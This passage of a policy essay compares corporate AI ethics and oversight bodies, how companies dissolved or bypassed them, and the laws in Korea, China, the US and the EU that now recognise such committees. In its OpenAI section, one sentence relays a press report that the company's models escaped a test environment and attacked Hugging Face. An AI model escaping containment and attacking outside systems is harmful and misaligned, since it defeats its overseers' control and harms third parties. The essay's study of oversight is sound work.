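The reviewers could not stop anything, but they had unusual freedom to investigate and publish. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that members had broad access to the unit's work, signed no non-disclosure agreements, and could commission experts they chose at DeepMind's expense. At first, DeepMind required only that they publish an annual report, but it later asked for five working days' notice of anything else they planned to publish. It also kept the final say over new members.

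The panel used this freedom to commission a security test, which found minor weaknesses, and a year later it was satisfied that DeepMind had dealt with them. It asked DeepMind to publish future contracts with public bodies, and DeepMind put its next two hospital contracts online. It also criticised DeepMind Health for neglecting the general public, and in 2018 it found that public engagement had changed more than any other part of the unit's work. DeepMind might have made some of these changes anyway, because it had good reason to improve its reputation after July 2017, when the UK's data protection regulator ruled that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind patient details to test Streams.

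In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers asked what would happen if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive changed the policy. The law would still apply, but the reviewers had concentrated on promises that went further than the law. "Could this all be ended?" they asked. They recommended that the company find ways to make its public commitments reliable even after a change of leader or a decision by its owners.

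Five months later, DeepMind announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, Google had first considered restructuring the panel, and members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. The reported doubts about access are hard to reconcile with the panel's own praise for its access a year earlier.

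DeepMind's website had promised that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. In BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the legal researcher Julia Powles called that promise "meaningless without a contractual back-up". The company replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. The hospitals' contracts restricted its use, so patients kept that protection but lost the people who had been checking and reporting on everything else. Google later shut down the Streams app.

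### Axon's board won an argument and then walked out

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, created an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on policing technology. Xconomy's *As Cities Ban Face Recognition, Body-Cam Firm Axon Also Nixes It* reports that Axon chose the first members and paid each up to $15,000 a year. The board was advisory, but its operating principles committed the company to consulting it.

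The board's best-known success came in 2019, when, after a year of study, it advised Axon not to develop face recognition for body cameras because the technology was too unreliable, especially across races and genders. Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon agreed. Several cities were then banning the technology, so the advice also fit where the market was heading, but Axon still gave up a product that some police forces wanted. The members later said the board's work had also led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, support legislation on licence plate readers, and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products.

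In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against it and listed the controls it would want if the company went ahead anyway. It was starting work on a public report when Axon announced a much larger plan on 2 June. After mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, the company proposed to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video.

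Nine of the twelve members resigned four days later because Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup's *Axon's ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023) that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan first. Smith said in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) that the drones could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety.

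Axon halted the project as the members left. The resignations therefore stopped it, at least for a while, after the vote had failed to. The Markup notes that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

Axon kept following the board's advice on face recognition after the board was gone. In December 2025, however, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), Axon's chief executive described the 2019 decision as a pause until the technology was ready. That is fair, since Axon had never ruled the technology out and the board had planned to look at it again. But Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting.

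### Twitter's council lost its audience before it lost its existence

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. Ortutay (2022) describes it as an advisory group of around 100 independent organisations that dealt with hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and similar problems. Members commented on policies and products, such as the Safety Mode feature, which Twitter tested in 2021. They had no say over individual posts or accounts.

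Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. According to CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), which sixteen former members signed, the company did not consult the full council after the sale and kept rescheduling its meetings. Senior staff meanwhile assured members that the work would continue. Three members resigned publicly on 8 December, saying that research showed users were becoming less safe. The signatories wrote that Twitter's leaders then amplified false claims about the council's role, and that the three who resigned received a lot of abuse.

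Twitter dissolved the council by email on 12 December, less than an hour before it was due to meet company representatives. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a member, published part of the message, in which Twitter promised to keep in touch through "bilateral or small group meetings" (CPJ, 2022). The company could still get advice that way, but the organisations would no longer hear what it was telling the others and would find it harder to object together.

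### What a legal duty would have changed

The duties most often proposed to protect such bodies are to consult them before certain decisions, to keep them in existence, and to publish reasons for overruling their advice.

| | Duty to consult | Bar on dissolution | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | No effect in nine days | The council survives, with the same dispute over members | No advice to overrule |
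| DeepMind Health's reviewers | They can comment before the transfer to Google | Annual reports continue under Google | An answer on how promises would survive a new owner |
| Axon's board | The schools plan reaches the board before the public | No effect, because the members left by choice | An explanation for going beyond the trial the board had rejected |
| Twitter's council | At least one proper meeting with the new management | The council survives, perhaps without meetings | Little effect, because nobody was asking for advice |

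A bar on dissolution would probably have made the most difference at DeepMind Health. Its review panel had access, a budget and a record of publishing criticism, but a corporate reorganisation ended its work. DeepMind's contracts with NHS hospital trusts, which are public bodies, could have prevented this without a statute by requiring the panel to continue for as long as the company handled patient data. Google would then have needed the hospitals' agreement to close the panel, much as OpenAI needs the Attorney General's to end the 2025 memorandum.

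At Twitter, a ban on dissolving its council would have achieved much less on its own. The new management had already stopped consulting the council and could have kept postponing meetings for years. Many of Israel's hospital ethics committees existed in law for a long time without meeting. Twitter's council would have needed a right to be heard on specified changes, such as a new policy on hate speech, and an authority willing to enforce that right. Its members would also have needed protection from public attacks by the company they advised, which none of the three duties provides.

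A duty to consult fits the Axon dispute best, because the company broke a commitment to consult its board. But the board would almost certainly have opposed the schools plan, and Axon could have heard its objections and announced the plan a month later anyway. The nine members who resigned might then have had a weaker case for doing so, since the company would have followed the rules. A legal duty to consult is most useful where the board can also publish its advice before the company acts. Axon's board was preparing a report, so even a short compulsory delay might have allowed it to make its objections public before the announcement.

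The members' reputations gave them power that no law had granted, but they could use it only once, by resigning. By the time Axon returned to face recognition, the nine who had resigned were commenting from outside the company. The legal obstacle to the face recognition trial in Edmonton came from a public authority. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner concluded the police had not obtained approval.

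Rules on membership would have been more relevant to Google's council than any of the three duties. An open nomination process might have brought out the objections to James before the announcement. It might also have started the same fight earlier, because Google's employees and its public affairs staff seem to have wanted different things from the council.

A duty to publish reasons would not have saved any of the four bodies. But such a duty takes little effort to meet, and it would have left a public record of what each company had decided to ignore.

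### Meta's Oversight Board has a trust and a contract

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board much more authority and independence. The board reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can refer cases to it. In AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019), the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the board's rulings would bind even him. Under its charter, trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

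No statute created Meta's Oversight Board. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so the company can't take back money it has already given. The board's other arrangements depend on documents that Meta agreed to. Since no public authority is a party to those documents, none can go to court to enforce them if Meta loses interest.

The arrangement covers all three duties that the other boards lacked, though some only weakly. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, lists Meta's commitments as referring difficult cases, consulting the board on broad policy questions and replying publicly to its recommendations. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the board's rulings on content are binding but its recommendations are not. Meta must therefore follow the board's rulings on individual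 posts, but it still decides the policies that affect billions of them.

Meta's Oversight Board made over 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta implemented about 75 percent of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. None of the four dissolved bodies left a record this well documented. These figures don't show how much the board changed at Meta, because a clearer notice to users and a new rule on political speech each count as one recommendation. Members who want a good success rate may also avoid recommending changes that Meta is sure to refuse.

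Meta has sometimes bypassed the board on large questions. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily and outside the company's normal procedure. Axon's board had made much the same complaint, but Meta's board stayed in office and kept issuing binding decisions, some about posts that the new rules allowed.

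The trust protects the board least when it comes to future funding. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. In May 2026, however, Meta added money to secure the board's work through 2028, an amount that heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* puts at $13 million. By comparison, Tolomia reports that in 2024 Meta had pledged at least $30 million a year.

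Meta can therefore shrink the board slowly but can't close it by email an hour before a meeting. That gives members time to look for alternatives. One option, according to Platformer, is for the trust to create a new body that does similar work for other technology companies. Twitter's council couldn't try anything like that because it had no money or legal existence of its own.

Members have also continued to criticise Meta in public. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of elections and of an Instagram account belonging to "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, while critics complained of suppression. The co-chairs issued their statement only five months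 after receiving the new money, with no promise of any after 2028. This is fairly good evidence that members feel free to speak, although public criticism is also the board's main way of showing that it is worth funding.

The Oversight Board's survival is weaker evidence. It began hearing cases in 2020, so by late 2026 it had lasted about as long as Twitter's council, which had no legal protection and collapsed within weeks of a change of owner. Zuckerberg, who proposed the board, still controls Meta, so nobody knows whether the trust would protect the board from an owner who wanted to close it.

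### OpenAI's safety teams are a different problem

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several internal safety teams since 2024. These teams did research and testing, and they reported to the managers whose products they assessed. A company needs to be able to move its own staff, so a change to such a team is harder to interpret than the closure of an outside board.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left at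 the same time. He had also been one of the nine who resigned from Axon's board. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team.

People disagree about what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

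OpenAI denies the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the publication, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides agree that different leaders now handle different risks, but they dispute whether this still amounts to a team, and outsiders can't settle that from an organisation chart. Biology specialists may do better work alongside other biologists, but a danger that combines two fields is easier to miss if nobody is responsible for both.

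A law against dissolving such teams would be a mistake. Managers could keep the name and move the best researchers elsewhere, while a company with a good reason to reorganise would need permission. A better law would require companies to have certain assessments done, make a named executive answer for them, and tell a regulator when they change who does the work. This would also help oversight bodies, since even a legally protected one like the SSC probably relies on employees for most of what it knows about a model.

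### Would companies have created boards with legal duties?

One objection to giving ethics boards legal protection is that companies would stop creating them. A manager can agree to an advisory board as an experiment because the company can end it. If the law made the board permanent and required the company to consult it, the company's lawyers would advise against creating one, and the public would be left without even a weak board.

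Legal duties might have discouraged companies from creating these boards at all. Even without such duties, few companies created bodies as open as DeepMind Health's panel. Its chair, Julian Huppert, called the arrangement "very unusual and brave" and knew of only one similar example, at the digital identity company Yoti. Google dropped its council after nine days of criticism, so it probably would not have announced one that it couldn't close. The weak boards also did some good, which might have been lost if fear of legal duties had prevented them. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for six years after its board advised against it, and DeepMind published contracts that it might otherwise have kept private.

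Meta voluntarily agreed to be bound by its Oversight Board's decisions and gave up control of the money it paid in. OpenAI accepted duties towards its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) so that California's Attorney General would not oppose its restructuring. Companies will evidently take on legal obligations if they get enough in return, whether that is public trust, someone else to make unpopular decisions, or an official's cooperation. None of the four companies whose boards ended had to choose between a legally protected board and no board, so their decisions are not evidence of how many would have refused a protected one.

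The objection is strongest against a law that adds duties only for companies that choose to have a board, because any company can avoid those duties by not having one. It is much weaker against a law that requires every company of a certain kind to have a board. But such a law would also cover unwilling companies, and compulsory safety committees did little to reduce accident rates in Ontario's unwilling firms.

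Lighter duties would discourage fewer companies. A law could let a company choose how long its board will last, but require notice and published reasons before the company closes it early. Google could have accepted this without much risk, since it had planned its council for only one year. DeepMind's reviewers would have had time to publish a final report on the move to Google. Even a month's notice would have let Twitter's council hold the meeting that the company kept postponing.

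## Which laws recognise internal AI oversight bodies, and how have companies responded?

Since the boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon and Twitter ended, South Korea and China have written AI ethics committees into law. California, New York and the European Union regulate how developers of the most capable models govern themselves, but none requires a particular committee. China's measures give an internal body the strongest recognition of any law in the table.

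| Law | What it expects inside the company | Form of recognition | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 28 | An ethics committee, if the company wants one | Permission, with light rules on members | Nobody, as far as having a committee is concerned |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Governance practices that the company describes and publishes | None for any particular body | State attorneys general |
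| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Someone responsible for overseeing risk, preferably a board committee or independent body | A loose duty for companies that sign | European Commission |
| China's 2026 trial measures | An ethics committee that reviews sensitive projects | A duty, rules on members, power to approve or stop, and supervision | Ministries and provincial authorities |

### South Korea permits a committee

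South Korea's framework act on AI, often called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 28 is titled "Establishment of private-sector self-regulatory AI ethics committees" in the English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). According to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, 2025), educational and research institutions whose staff develop AI, companies in the AI business, and other organisations added by presidential decree may each set up a committee to help them comply with the national ethics principles.

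A committee can check whether the organisation's research, development and use of AI follow the principles, and inspect the work and its results. It can investigate safety problems and human rights violations, train staff, and write ethical guidelines for its own field. A final clause lets it do anything else needed to put the principles into practice.

The organisation decides how to set up and run the committee, but the members can't all be of one sex. Some must have the knowledge and experience to judge social and ethical questions, and some must come from outside the organisation. The minister may issue standard guidelines to help committees work fairly and impartially.

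A committee that carried out all these tasks would be demanding. But the company still chooses its members, and Article 28 gives them no power to stop a product and no protection against removal. Google's 2019 council would probably have met the membership rules, since it consisted of eight outside experts, both men and women, but Article 28 would not have prevented Google from closing it after nine days.

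The law professor Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, puts the act's maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, about $20,000. Companies can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative when they need one, or disobeying an official order, but not for lacking an ethics committee.

Other parts of the act do bind companies. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a US technology policy think tank, separates the voluntary Articles 27 to 30 from the binding Articles 31 to 36. Under the binding articles, a company that uses more than a set amount of computing to train a system must manage its risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the ministry. A company whose AI could seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as in hiring or medical care, must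 arrange human oversight and keep records of its safety measures. Companies can give all this work to engineers or lawyers. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that Korean law does not generally require a dedicated AI committee, and that management usually leads on AI while the board oversees material risks.

For the first seven months, committees also had no principles under the act to check anything against. The South Korean government issued them on 21 August 2026 in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), or Korean AI Ethics Principles. The document sets out three values and seven principles, including privacy, safety and reliability. Neither the principles nor the government's explanatory notes create legal duties.

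The principles are not ranked. When two conflict, the government advises the people involved to find a balance that suits the case. Suppose a hospital's committee has to decide whether a developer may use more patient records to make a diagnostic tool more reliable. Allowing it would favour reliability and refusing would favour privacy, so the committee could comply with the principles either way. This leaves room for judgement, but it also means that outsiders can rarely show that a committee made the wrong decision. The government plans to publish a self-assessment checklist, which may give committees firmer guidance.

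### California and New York enforce what companies write

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes.

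A company could meet SB 53's governance requirement with a powerful committee, a single responsible executive, or a set of sign-off rules, but it must follow whatever framework it publishes. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. SB 53 therefore gives a safety committee some legal backing only if the company chooses to write the committee's powers into its framework.

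SB 53 does more for individual employees. Staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents can tell the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Employees who sit on an internal safety body would often qualify for the protection against retaliation. It may not help a member whom management removes for voting against a launch, because a vote is not necessarily a report of danger.

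New York's RAISE Act was initially slightly more specific: the version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under those terms, it applies from 1 January 2027, so companies had no duties under it in 2026. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

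The agreed terms also create an office for frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. This office could matter more than the wording of the duties, because attorneys general tend to act after something has gone wrong, while a permanent office can ask a company each year what its safety committee looked at and what happened next. Federal inspectors of IRBs showed how much difference such questions make, although they mostly asked about paperwork.

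### The EU code prefers a committee

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission enforces the act and, since August 2026, has been able to fine these providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

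The code is more specific about internal bodies than SB 53. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole process is adequate. Oversight belongs with the board in its supervisory role or with another suitable independent body, such as a council. A company is presumed to have met this part of the code if it gives oversight to a specific board committee or an independent body and fills the other roles as the code suggests.

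This presumption gives a company a small legal benefit, mainly for having the right structure. US judges gave employers similar credit for grievance procedures that nobody had tested. The code somewhat reduces the danger of rewarding an untested structure, since it also requires companies to give the responsible people enough staff, money and information, and to let employees challenge decisions about risk. But the company still chooses the oversight body's members and decides whether the body can stop a release.

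### China requires a committee that can say no

On 3 April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI, which took effect the same day. An unofficial translation appears in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development.

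China's 2026 measures require universities, research institutions, hospitals and companies that do AI work to set up an ethics committee in accordance with the country's 2023 general measures on science ethics, which impose this duty where research touches on ethically sensitive fields. Organisations must give the committee staff, offices and money, and take "effective measures" to let it work independently. Geopolitechs reads the 2026 measures as requiring a committee at every organisation that develops AI, but the text is less strict. It also includes instructions for organisations without a committee, which would make little sense if every organisation had to have one.

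The 2023 measures set most of the membership rules. A committee must have at least seven members, including both men and women and at least one person from outside the organisation. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. The 2026 measures add that members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members from these different fields must attend a full review meeting. Outside consultants may advise but not vote.

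Imagine that a company in Shenzhen wants to develop a headset that reads brain signals and tries to improve the wearer's mood. The review would go as follows:

1. The project leader sends the committee a plan that covers the algorithm, the sources of data, the expected users and the funding. The leader also submits an assessment of the ethical risks, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow the rules.
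2. Within 30 days, the committee approves the project, approves it with changes or refuses it. It can take longer over complex cases.
3. If the committee refuses, the leader has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee must decide again within seven working days.
4. If the committee approves, the company must apply for expert re-examination, because systems that join people and machines and strongly affect emotions are on a national high-risk list. The provincial authority assembles a group of experts, who have 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was sound.
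5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion. It then reviews the project again at least every six months and can suspend or end it.

If nobody asks for more time, the headset company gets an answer in about two months. A project that poses no more risk than everyday life can get a shorter review by two or more members, but if they have any doubt or disagree, it goes to the full committee. In an emergency, the whole review should take no more than 72 hours.

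Chinese committees therefore have a power that Korean ones lack. Experts from outside the company also check the committees' work on high-risk projects before those projects go ahead, so they can still change the outcome. The measures do not specify what happens if a committee disagrees with the experts. An American IRB, by contrast, decides alone, and federal officials review its records later, if at all.

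The high-risk list also covers systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake. All three categories were already among the seven in the 2023 measures. But a project can skip the expert review if other rules already require registration, filing or approval and take ethics into account. The 2026 measures give the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI as examples, and many public chatbots and recommendation systems fall under one of those. The outside check on some of the country's most widely used AI products may therefore come from filing officials, who also care about content and security, rather than from ethics experts.

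A company without a suitable committee can use a service centre, which local authorities or ministries set up with an existing organisation. The 2023 measures had already allowed one organisation to use another's committee. Service centres resemble the commercial boards that review American drug trials, and both are subject to government supervision. A service centre cannot carry out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project. But the required application documents do not expressly include earlier refusals, so a small company that dislikes one centre's answer could perhaps try another, as drug sponsors have done with review boards.

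Organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and file annual reports on both. The measures set no fines of their own but refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, among other rules. The law on scientific progress allows authorities to end publicly funded projects that breach research ethics, recover the money, and temporarily bar those responsible from such funding. These penalties are a serious threat to universities but less so to privately funded companies, unless they also break a data law.

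The draft that the industry ministry published for comment in August 2025 already included the committees, the service centres and the expert re-examination. The title changed from "managing" AI ethics in the draft to "reviewing" it in the final version. The main choice, to rely on the host's own committee and add outside experts for a short list of projects, dates from 2023. Companies working in sensitive fields have therefore had more than two years to set up a committee, so the 2026 measures don't give researchers a clean starting point.

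### How many committees exist and what they have done

Companies in both countries had ethics bodies before these laws. The Chinese company SenseTime set up an AI ethics council in 2020, and Alibaba created a technology ethics committee in 2022. The Korean internet company Kakao formed a group-wide committee the same year. Park, Cho and Lim (2024) note in *A Tough Balancing Act* that various Korean technology companies had announced their own AI ethics and governance principles. Jang, Noh and colleagues, at Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, surveyed the units and safety frameworks that major Korean and foreign companies had set up to deal with AI risk.

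The number of Korean companies that have formed a committee under Article 28 is unknown. The article does not require registration, and a company has no obvious reason to announce that its existing committee now falls under the act. A count would not by itself show how many committees were formed because of the act, since most might have existed before 2026 and the rest might have been set up for customers or investors.

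An industry official told The Korea Times that the new principles contain things AI companies "obviously need to do anyway" and have little practical effect. If that is right, committees that check compliance with the principles will seldom find a violation. Korean startups have complained about the burden of the act as a whole, and some have been unaware of what it requires, according to Park. These startups are unlikely to put an optional committee ahead of duties that carry fines.

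In 2021, while the act was still a bill, a software industry lobby group that represents Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, among others, stressed the independence of private ethics committees in its comments to the Korean government, according to Park. Since it speaks for industry, the group may have meant independence from the ministry more than from management. Article 28 gives the committees independence from the ministry, because the minister can only issue guidelines, but it gives them little independence from management.

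China's government should know much more, because organisations have to register their committees and report on them every year. But the 2026 measures do not require it to publish the reports, and outsiders do not know how many companies have registered, how many projects their committees have refused, or what changes they have demanded. It would be especially useful to know how many projects went to outside experts and how often those experts disagreed with a company's committee. If the experts never disagree, the committee may be careful or the experts may be lenient. Frequent disagreement would at least show that the experts do not simply approve the committee's decisions.

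Chinese companies may have one reason to take their committees seriously. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethical review when they file an algorithm with the authorities, although the measures contain no such rule. If officials insist on the proof in practice, a company needs its committee's approval to reach the market, much as an American hospital needs its IRB's approval to start a trial. The company then can't ignore the committee, but it also has a strong interest in quick approval, and members who work for the company will know that their careers depend on it.

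### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI's response to the laws of California and the EU is much easier to study, because the company published it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the document that SB 53 requires and also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI has also kept its older Preparedness Framework in force.

The two documents differ in how they describe the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff that reviews evidence about a model's dangers and the measures against them. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework.

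| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's risk | The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment", and the group's recommendations inform the written justification |
| Deciding on release | OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation | Names no decision-maker and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
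| Role of the SSC | Oversees the leadership's decisions | Receives material updates to the framework |
| Changing the document | The group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation | The legal function oversees the process, and the group is one of several parties that can propose changes |
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |

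Neither document gives the Safety Advisory Group a veto. In the older one, every major judgement about risk goes through the group, and a reader can, at least in principle, tell when the leadership has gone against its advice. The newer one mentions the group in three places: its recommendations help to justify a release, outside experts may assist it, and it can suggest updates to the framework. The sentence about justifying a release ends with "as available and appropriate", which may apply only to the outside experts or may mean that OpenAI can do without the group's recommendation as well.

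The legal function has a larger role. It oversees updates, determines which ones OpenAI needs to make, and sets the factors for the framework's yearly assessment. Material updates then go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. The framework does not give either body the right to reject an update. Lawyers are well suited to keeping the framework in line with the law, but they are less likely than the safety researchers to notice that a test has stopped working, so correcting such a problem depends heavily on whether the two groups talk.

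OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the EU code. OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to that subsidiary's board of directors, which gives the Commission a responsible body in the EU. It is unclear how independent the board is, since a parent company normally appoints and removes the directors of a subsidiary it owns. OpenAI's framework does not name the board's members, provide them with staff or an independent source of information, or mention a power to keep a model out of Europe. However, the directors of an Irish company have their own legal duties, which might make them ask harder questions than a committee of managers would.

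The EU code presumes that a company has arranged oversight properly if it uses a specific board committee or an independent body. OpenAI chose the full board of a subsidiary, although it already had a safety committee, the SSC, at the top of its structure. The SSC would have been a more obvious choice, since it deals with releases and its chair does not sit on the company's board. A possible explanation is that European regulators prefer to deal with the legal entity responsible in Europe. The EU code has produced a second overseer for the same models, and the framework does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

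### Is the new framework a weaker one?

The advocacy group Not For Private Gain called the document watered down, and it has a good case on governance. Because SB 53 makes the framework enforceable, every precise promise creates a legal risk. OpenAI could easily break a promise such as "the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release", and the breach would be easy to prove. Its actual wording would be much harder to enforce. For instance, the framework states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, without identifying who approves it. If managers released a model against the group's advice, the Attorney General would struggle to find a sentence in the governance provisions that they had broken.

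OpenAI presents the document as a legal baseline. It says the two frameworks together describe what the company does, with the older one covering practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI has sensible reasons to keep them separate. California and the EU each define risk differently and tie legal duties to specific computing thresholds, while OpenAI wants to be free to change its internal methods as the science improves. The company might also write fewer internal rules if all of them were legally enforceable.

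The new framework is also stronger in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, and adds a category for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and a general one for loss of control, although OpenAI calls its approach to both partly exploratory. The list of dangers alone would suggest that the law had made OpenAI promise more.

For the EU, the document is only a summary, and the code requires companies to give the Commission the full framework, which may well describe the Safety Advisory Group in detail. For California, the published document is the framework itself. Its section on responsibilities refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides about releases. The Attorney General could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of what OpenAI must follow. OpenAI could reply that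 it mentioned the appendix for information and deliberately kept the documents separate. Until a court or the Attorney General takes a position, staff in the Safety Advisory Group can't count on the law to protect their role.

The SSC is in a better position than the Safety Advisory Group because its power to halt a release comes from the 2025 memorandum, so it keeps that power even though the new framework does not mention it.

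SB 53 seems to have made OpenAI cautious about what it promises an internal body will do, but the Safety Advisory Group may have reviewed every model since May 2026 exactly as before. The next revision of the Preparedness Framework should be informative. OpenAI could reduce the group's role there without amending the newer framework it published for California, and if it did, the critics would have been right to worry.

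## What have safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic done with legal backing?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has its powers set out in an agreement with a public authority, which the boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon lacked. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses some of its directors, but it has no comparable agreement with a regulator.

### The committee before the agreement

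OpenAI's board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The board named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Their first task was to send safety recommendations to the full board within 90 days. Altman was therefore helping to review his own company's practices and sat on the board that received the recommendations.

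Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's safety committee in June. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Morris (2024) reports in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches as well as make recommendations. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that OpenAI called it an "independent Board oversight committee". Its members still sat on the board that governed the business, so they had become more independent of Altman than of the company.

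On 15 September 2024, the nonprofit's board adopted the resolution that gave the SSC these powers. Delaware's Attorney General began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring on 9 October. OpenAI may have expected officials to take an interest in its governance, but it strengthened the committee before any agreement obliged it to.

### What OpenAI agreed to

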